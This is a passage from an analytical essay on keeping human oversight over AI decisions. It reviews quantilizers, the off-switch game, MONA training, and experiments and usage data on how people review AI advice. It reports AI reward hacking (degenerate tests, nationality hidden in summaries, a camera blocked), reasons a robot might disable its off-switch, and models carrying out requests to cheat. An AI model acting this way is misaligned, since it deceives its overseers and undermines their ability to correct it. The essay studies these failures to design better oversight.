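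The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted range. If 100 of the 1,000 procedures were disastrous and scored highest, the 10% quantilizer would always choose one of them. The range might also come from records of what clerks have done. If clerks have often refused people with irregular earnings because those files take longest, the quantilizer could make such refusals up to ten times as common.

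Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. Suppose harm requires three particular choices in a row, each of which scores well. Quantilizing each choice separately can make that sequence 1,000 times (10 × 10 × 10) as likely as under the trusted range. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

A quantilizer does little by itself to support reflection or objection, since it can act without anyone seeing its choice. It might also make reasons harder to give. A claimant who asks why the office follows a certain procedure would learn that a program picked it at random from a hundred good ones. However, somebody had to approve the trusted range, and that person can answer for what it contained.

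### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a limit on authority instead. It models a robot that is designed to act in a person's interest but is uncertain whether a particular action would serve that interest. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

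Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. An attentive person would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is worth 4 more because the person prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person always chooses correctly whether to switch a robot off, the robot does at least as well by waiting for that choice as by acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing by waiting, and one that thinks the person might make a mistake has a reason to disable the switch. The researchers concluded that designers should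 make machines uncertain about what people want.

The original game puts no price on waiting and does not include a reviewer who stops reading. Suppose the person approves a share *r* of cases unread, and each review costs *c* in salary and delay, which the office pays even if nobody opens the file. Unread cases are worth 4 and the others 8, so waiting is worth 8 − 4*r* − *c*. This is better than acting at once only if

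4(1 − *r*) > *c*.

The benefit of human review is proportional to the share of files the clerk reads. If a review costs 1, it is worthwhile as long as she reads more than a quarter of the files. If it costs 3, she must read more than three quarters. If she reads one file in ten, the office gains 0.4 per case before costs, and if she reads none, the office pays for reviews that change nothing.

The 4 in the condition is the chance of a bad action (20%) multiplied by the loss it causes (20). If better software reduced that chance to 2%, even perfect review would be worth only 0.4 per case. This gives some support to Branwen's argument that people become a burden as machines improve. But if each remaining error caused a loss of 200, perfect review would again be worth 4. The case for keeping a reviewer is therefore strongest where errors are severe, even if they are rare.

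A careful reviewer can still make mistakes. If she stops every bad action but also blocks one good action in ten, reviewing a file gains 3.2 instead of 4. If she blocks half of the good actions, reviewing gains nothing, even if it is free.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general condition for a person who makes mistakes. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of its other two choices is

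Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Suppose the action looks good on average. If a clerk approves everything, her choices don't depend on the action's value and she never overrides the robot, so both terms are zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. If she decides by tossing a coin, the first term is still zero but she blocks half the proposals, so waiting does harm.

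As an extreme case, they imagined a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The same reasoning could lead an office to remove a clerk's veto because she is too busy to use it well. But the clerk's poor judgement, unlike the toddler's, may result from her workload, which the office can reduce.

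Designers also cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In the model, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game has only one person and one decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. They also assume that the robot is trying to serve the person, which nobody can assume of a trained model. A model may also accept an interruption without recognising it as one. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles, a version of the Qwen model scored well for not resisting interruption because it misidentified the interruption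 square as an object to collect.

### MONA: approval of one step at a time

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way to build human judgement into a system's training. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to the immediate reward and all later rewards. Suppose the benefits software sends claimants a confusing letter. The letter earns no reward, but some claimants then miss a deadline, which lets the software close their cases and earn one. Ordinary training would credit the letter for those closures, so the software would learn to write confusing letters. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking because neither step would earn the full reward alone.

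MONA bases the letter's reward only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be to the rest of the task, not on the cases closed later. An overseer who sees no merit in a confusing letter will not approve of it, even if she has never thought of the trick with the deadline. The system can still learn to plan, but mainly in ways that make sense to her.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were varied. With ordinary training, the model learned to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA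 model wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary training earned the higher measured score, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second test, a model summarised each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided the case from its own summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Each rewarded answer earned +1 and every other answer −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, making identical finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

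Checking the summaries for forbidden words did not prevent this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a clerk to check an AI's summary, because each of these summaries could look acceptable on its own.

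The third test was a grid puzzle in which the system had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The system could earn extra reward by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the published data and found that ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and perfect approval, the rate was zero, and the system did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

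### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA nearly always earns less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This is no loss if the extra reward came from cheating, but the system will also fail to learn excellent strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

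That example may exaggerate the drawback. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, replied that people can judge ideas better than they can invent them. He often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have thought of, so he expects a system trained on such judgements to outperform the people who make them. He also said that collecting the approval is expensive.

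The size of a step also matters, because MONA offers no protection within a step. In the programming test, a model could still write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. Lindner suggested having an agent work for an hour before someone assesses its approach, instead of judging only the result after a day. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do irreparable harm.

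How overseers form their opinions also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each loan summary on the result a fixed copy of the model reached from it, the hidden use of nationality came back. The approval had become another measure of outcomes, and the system learned to exploit it. An overseer therefore has to ask whether a step makes sense, not just whether it leads to a good score.

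The MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, on the grounds that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face eighteen months later went on for several days, which suggests that developers may not always notice in time.

### Later tests

MONA's best results depend on good approval, which a busy organisation may not be able to supply. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera puzzle with a simple model trained to predict which actions were acceptable. In the best run, the system never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that it may have avoided cheating only because it was too poorly trained to manage it. The training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

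In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found no difference between the methods. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to collude but settled into normal bidding under both methods. Lindner said in June 2025 that MONA still lacked realistic demonstrations. Neither MONA nor quantilizers seemed clearly better to him, and he wanted someone to compare them in practice.

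In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tried to make what a system has learned readable. One language model follows written instructions, and a second rewrites them to raise the first one's score, while the first model's weights stay fixed.

In one of the three tasks, the score rewarded agreeing with a user's delusion if the user seemed to trust AI, and answering sensibly otherwise. The rewritten instructions described this strategy openly, whereas an ordinarily trained model rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Across the three tasks, optimising the instructions generally increased reward hacking and reduced true performance. Deleting the passages that encouraged reward hacking lowered the measured score, but it reduced the hacking and improved true performance.

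This would give a manager at the benefits office something she could read and object to. If the software's instructions said to refuse every claim with a missing document, she could cross out the line. But the experiment made hacks fairly easy to detect. A language model did the deleting and knew which hack to look for, and in most runs the researchers had asked the second model to look for hacks. They also chose hacks simple enough to carry out without step-by-step reasoning. A manager might have to read a long document without knowing what was wrong with it.

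### What the models leave out

The break-even condition treats the share of unread files, *r*, as fixed, but in an office it depends on fatigue and on the quota a manager sets. Suppose a clerk can read 60 files a day properly, but the office sends her 300 and she approves 80% of them unread. Using the earlier figures, her work prevents losses of 60 × 4 = 240 but costs 300, at 1 per review. If the office sent her only 60 files, she would prevent the same losses at a cost of 60. The other 240 cases would go ahead without review, as they effectively did before. The office would do better still if it could pick the 60 riskiest files. Measuring *r* requires experiments and records from working systems.

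The models also count gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. In the benefits office, the family bears most of the loss from a wrong decision, while the office pays for the review. If the office bears only 2 of the 20 points lost, perfect review is worth 0.4 to it, so it will refuse to pay 1 for a check that saves people 4 overall. Continuing payments during an appeal would narrow the gap between the family's loss and the office's, as would a regulator or court that made the office pay compensation.

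Like the idea of meaningful human control, the three designs do not specify whose aims the system should serve. A quantilizer ranks actions by whatever score somebody gives it, and the robot in the off-switch game would defer to a minister whether the minister's aims were good or bad. In the loan test, a score of 0.4 was better than a higher one only because the researchers had already decided that nationality should not count.

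The researchers could also compare each measured score with a true score they had written themselves. A benefits office has no such true score. It learns about its mistakes from audits, appeals and clerks who notice that something is wrong, and it could eliminate all of these sources in trying to close more cases.

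## Controlled experiments: do people reflect and object when they work with AI?

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, because they choose the questions and often the AI's answers. They can also randomly assign people to work with or without a particular limit and compare the results.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. The participants ranged from doctors to crowdworkers, who do small jobs online for pay. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). People with AI did better than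 people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

One team's results help explain this. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

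Most of those systems predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected mistakes, but the pattern matches the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

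If the benefits software is more accurate than the clerk, her approval may therefore make the office less accurate, as Branwen argued from the example of chess. But the comparison covers only what the experimenters scored, so *g* does not include the benefit of a clerk noticing that the office is pursuing the wrong aim.

The design of the experiments may also partly explain the poor results. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Their average result was better (*g* = 0.22), but it rests on four comparisons and could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, these findings are a reason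 to try limiting the software's task, for instance to checking incomes, before relying on a clerk to approve its complete decisions.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

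Participants answered seven such questions, and most could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people took part at a university laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with it scored 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%.

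The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave wrong answers that people tend to think of on their own, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did.

A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. On a question answered without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the deadline, people who had used the chatbot at least twice scored 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. A manager who saw only the cases where the chatbot was right might conclude that it had made tight deadlines harmless.

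In a third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% in the control group. Even so, they answered only 46% of questions correctly when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, compared with 64% without it.

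We can apply these rates to the off-switch example, where perfect review of a case was worth 4 points. A reviewer who stops a share *s* of the bad actions and blocks a share *b* of the good ones adds 4*s* − 8*b*. The control group rejected 20% of wrong answers and 12.4% of right ones, which gives 0.80 − 0.99 = −0.19, so its review would do slightly more harm than good. The group with money and feedback rejected 42.3% and 7.8%, which gives 1.69 − 0.62 = 1.07, barely enough to offset a 1-point deduction for doing the review. This calculation is only an illustration, since a clerk's work differs from answering riddles, but it suggests that a reviewer's working conditions can determine whether the review is worth having.

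### Giving up on "I don't know"

A clerk who is unsure about a file can ask for another document or pass it to a colleague, but first she has to recognise that she does not know the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to recognise this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, so that its advice would nearly always be wrong.

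In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could ask an AI declined 6% of the time. In a replication with ready-made wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average reported confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Participants with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, when they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before each question. People without AI who faced the same stakes declined 41% of the time.

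In the last experiment, people saw the advice automatically instead of having to request it. They declined 1% of the time without stakes and 7% with them, almost the same as when they had to request it. Requiring the software to give advice only when the clerk asks might therefore change little, although this compares two separate experiments.

The results show that people stopped treating their own ignorance as a reason to hold back. They don't show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers deliberately used a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. Stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The results also don't show that the participants were foolish, since someone used to good answers from AI had no obvious reason to distrust this model's answers.

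### Learning which advice to trust

People might become more careful once they have seen a system fail. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model told to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was right every time, half the time or never during the first four conversations, depending on the group.

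When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that people could not tell the two apart. The instructions had warned everyone that the assistant might be wrong, but this general warning did not make up for the lack of feedback on particular mistakes.

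Feedback helped people less when they were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth conversation, about a question on which the student had little confidence, it persuaded them 61% of the time. Students could tell that it was often wrong but not whether it was mistaken or trying to mislead them.

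In another experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. The participants were students or other volunteers who discussed puzzles, often for a minute or two, with a model instructed to persuade them. Benefits software has no such instructions. However, the finding about feedback is relevant to any office where clerks never learn the outcomes of their decisions. If a family appeals successfully and somebody tells the clerk, she learns that the software was wrong. She learns nothing from families who give up, so she may keep trusting software that wrongly refuses people who seldom appeal.

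### Learning to check the work

Reviewers also need the skill to recognise a mistake. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined how people acquire that skill. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

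The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of a possible 27. The paper gives the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most useful for checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

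Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. This suggests limiting an assistant for learners to explaining, without writing code. The trial did not test that limit, because people chose how to work, and those who asked about concepts may have been keener or more able to begin with.

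In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. An employer who wants trainees to practise without AI may also have to decide whether to monitor them or trust them to comply.

### Setting a goal and leaving the cheating to a machine

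The experiments so far concern people who receive a machine's advice. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied people who give a machine instructions. It used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll in private and earn one cent for each point they report, so someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 earns four cents more than they should.

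In the first experiment, 597 people did this for ten rolls. Some reported the results themselves and others told a machine how to report them.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

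A second experiment had 801 participants, and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

A participant who writes rules for the machine has to spell out the lie, with something like "if the die shows 2, report 6", whereas one who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine misreport without explicitly telling it to. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make dishonesty easier because people need not see themselves as having asked for it.

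This matters for how an office should limit a system's authority. Suppose managers tell their software to reduce spending and it starts refusing every claim with a document missing. The managers can say they never asked for that. If the software could follow only rules they had approved, somebody would have had to write "refuse any claim with a document missing", and a colleague could have objected to that rule. Restricting what the software may work out for itself makes the managers aware of what they are ordering, so they could answer for it under the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

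Explicit rules do not guarantee honesty. The fall from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, who had expected people writing rules to behave much like people reporting for themselves. The stakes were tiny, and some participants may have thought taking a few cents from an experimenter was harmless.

In the same project, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned more if they complied. In the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, the human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for full cheating. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

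These results give some support to the argument that replacing officials with AI removes people who might refuse. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and whether they refused depended on their instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder about fairness, but a ban like that works only if someone has foreseen the particular abuse.

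### Who gets the blame

If people delegate wrongdoing to avoid feeling responsible, it matters whether others still hold them responsible. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked participants to judge people who had received advice to act selfishly or generously. When someone had followed selfish advice, participants assigned an average share of responsibility of 37.8 to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI. The difference is very small, given that individual answers varied by about 25 points either side of those averages. A clerk should not expect the public to excuse what she did because software recommended it.

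People who set goals may be blamed less than those who carry them out. In one scenario in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, one party tells another to make money, and the other decides to do it by hacking banks. Participants gave more blame to whichever party did the hacking, whether it was the person or the AI. This tendency could reduce the blame on a manager who only sets a target and increase it on a clerk who carries out the software's recommendation, as in a moral crumple zone.

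Felt responsibility is harder to study. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants read about being on a team with either an AI or a human employee. They used sliders to show who was most responsible for the outcome, whom it had depended on and who should take most of the punishment. Asking these questions separately is useful because a person can accept responsibility and still think punishment is unfair. But because the team was imagined, the answers can't show whether people who feel responsible check their work more carefully.

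### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function, such as a hospital checklist, interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such functions on 199 crowdworkers who received advice from an AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but was sometimes wrong.

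One group worked without AI. Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups had a forcing function:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to choose an answer first and could then revise it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

People accepted wrong suggestions less often with the forcing functions, taken together, than with explanations alone. Some participants still followed bad advice on meals they would have got right by themselves. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The forcing functions mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they like mental effort.

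A 30-second wait on each file would also add two and a half hours to the day of a clerk who handles 300. The wait would be useful if she read the file in that time, but if she were behind on her quota, she might open the next one instead. An office could limit the delay to decisions that would stop someone's income.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment (*n* = 373) in which participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions alert fatigue among doctors and research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

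Deciding before seeing advice may also protect people less than it appears to. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone gave an answer and a confidence rating before the conversation began, yet many then changed their minds for a bad reason. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may still have helped somewhat.

There is less evidence on counterarguments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the 2021 experiment showed that people rely less on AI if they must consider why it might be wrong, but none of that experiment's three designs included this step. Counterarguments from an AI can fail to help. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant argued against every student's last answer and was right in half the cases. Most of the students changed their minds, but their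 accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. To be useful, an AI critic has to be right more often than the person it criticises, or at least give reasons that the person can check.

Another design limits how often the AI gives advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or only on some decisions, selected at random. The advice was always sound, and nobody learned whether they had been right. When advice came less often, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of it, apparently because they found it less tiring to compare the advice with their own opinion. People who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less of it.

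This limit made confident people more receptive to advice, which was good because the advice was sound. It might be harmful if the advice were bad. An office could therefore learn from this experiment how to keep experienced clerks open to its software's advice, but not how to make them better at catching the software's mistakes.

### From the laboratory to the office

The experiments touch on all five kinds of limit, but unevenly.

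| Limit | What experiments have compared | What an office would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Shared tasks with divided ones, across different studies | Whether dividing the work helps when nothing else changes |
| Authority | Immediate advice with advice on request or after a first answer | Whether a right of appeal changes how carefully officials decide |
| Conditions | Advice on every decision with advice on a random selection | Whether people judge better if the AI handles only familiar cases |
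| Optimisation | Setting rules with setting a goal | Whether capping the system's optimisation helps people notice a bad aim |
| Pace | Immediate advice with a 30-second delay | What a lower daily quota does over several months |

The experiments on advice used tasks with correct answers, so they tested whether people caught errors, not whether they questioned an aim. None gave a person in the claimant's position a chance to object. Versions (c) and (d) of the benefits office differ in whether payments continue during an appeal, and the effect of that difference remains untested.

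Professionals may do better than these participants because they know their field and could lose their jobs, while crowdworkers risk only a few cents. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. But Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. A forcing function that encouraged such doctors to trust themselves could make their decisions worse.

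Other differences suggest that it is harder to reflect and object in the office. In many of the experiments, the AI was wrong at least half the time. If office software is wrong in one case in fifty, following it is usually sensible, but the clerk may stop checking for errors. She also works all day for years, while the programmers' trial took about an hour. That trial measured how people learn a skill. Only longer studies, such as one of doctors who perform colonoscopies, can show whether people lose skills they already have.

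An office can test how well its own reviewers catch errors. At airports, X-ray software sometimes inserts an image of a fake weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag, and managers count how many of these the security staff find. A benefits office could also mix test files with known errors in with the real ones, before any decision takes effect, and give the clerks feedback that their normal work lacks.

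## Observation of systems in use: approvals, skills and operating limits

Companies and hospitals that use AI keep records of what people do in ordinary work, when no experimenter has planted errors. These records can cover far more people than an experiment. They are weaker evidence about causes, because people usually choose how to use a system, and much of the data comes from companies studying their own products.

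### Approving a coding agent's requests

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. In the later data, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

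Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic defined a turn as the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

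One explanation for the high approval rates is the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which leads people to approve requests without checking them. Anthropic's February study proposed a more favourable explanation, that experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

### Rubber-stamping or supervision by exception

An approval rate cannot show how carefully users review requests without some idea of how many requests deserved approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user rejects those 30, and a careless user rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user stops only about one harmful request on average.

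Two pieces of evidence help to tell these users apart. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which supports the less favourable reading. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task before starting it, users reject the plan 39% of the time. A plan shows what the agent is about to do and why, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a single command is usually routine and its purpose may be hard to see. Some rejections are probably requests for small changes, but even those users have read at least part of the plan.

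The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret because people who have turned off approvals have fewer other ways to object, so some of their interruptions may replace rejections they would once have made. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and to change the requirements in only 5%. Claude classified the interruptions, so these percentages are approximate.

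Supervision by exception also depends on someone noticing the exception. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people are likely to watch a screen closely for that long. Claude partly compensates by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A person who relies on these questions will miss any mistake Claude makes confidently.

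Each reading is probably right about different decisions. People seem to approve single commands by reflex and to think harder about plans. If so, a limit that requires approval for every action uses up attention that would do more good elsewhere.

In February, Anthropic argued that regulators should not require such approval, and in August it began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, another AI model checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

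Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or had safer projects. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic benefits commercially if customers let its agents run for longer.

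Some of auto mode's limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation. For example, the checking model should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that limits given only as instructions have failed in tests.

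### Could a benefits office supervise by exception?

The clerk with 300 files a day might do more good by reviewing the software's rules and a few unusual cases. She can object to a written rule before it affects anyone, as a user can with a coding agent's plan.

However, Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because programmers can test it. A benefits office cannot test its decisions like this, so the exceptions would have to come from appeals or random checks.

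People may also be least involved where their involvement would be most useful. Anthropic studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A complex task can have too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

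By the same method, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, which makes it less worrying that some were taken without prior approval. Version (c) of the benefits office has a similar advantage over version (d), because in (c) payments continue during an appeal.

### Handing over judgement in conversation

A chatbot that only displays text leaves every action to its user, who may still do whatever it suggests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They were interested in three ways a conversation could lead people away from their own judgement:

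- The chatbot confirms a false or unfounded belief, for example that the user's relatives are spying on them.
- The user asks the chatbot to make moral judgements for them, for example about whether a partner is a bad person.
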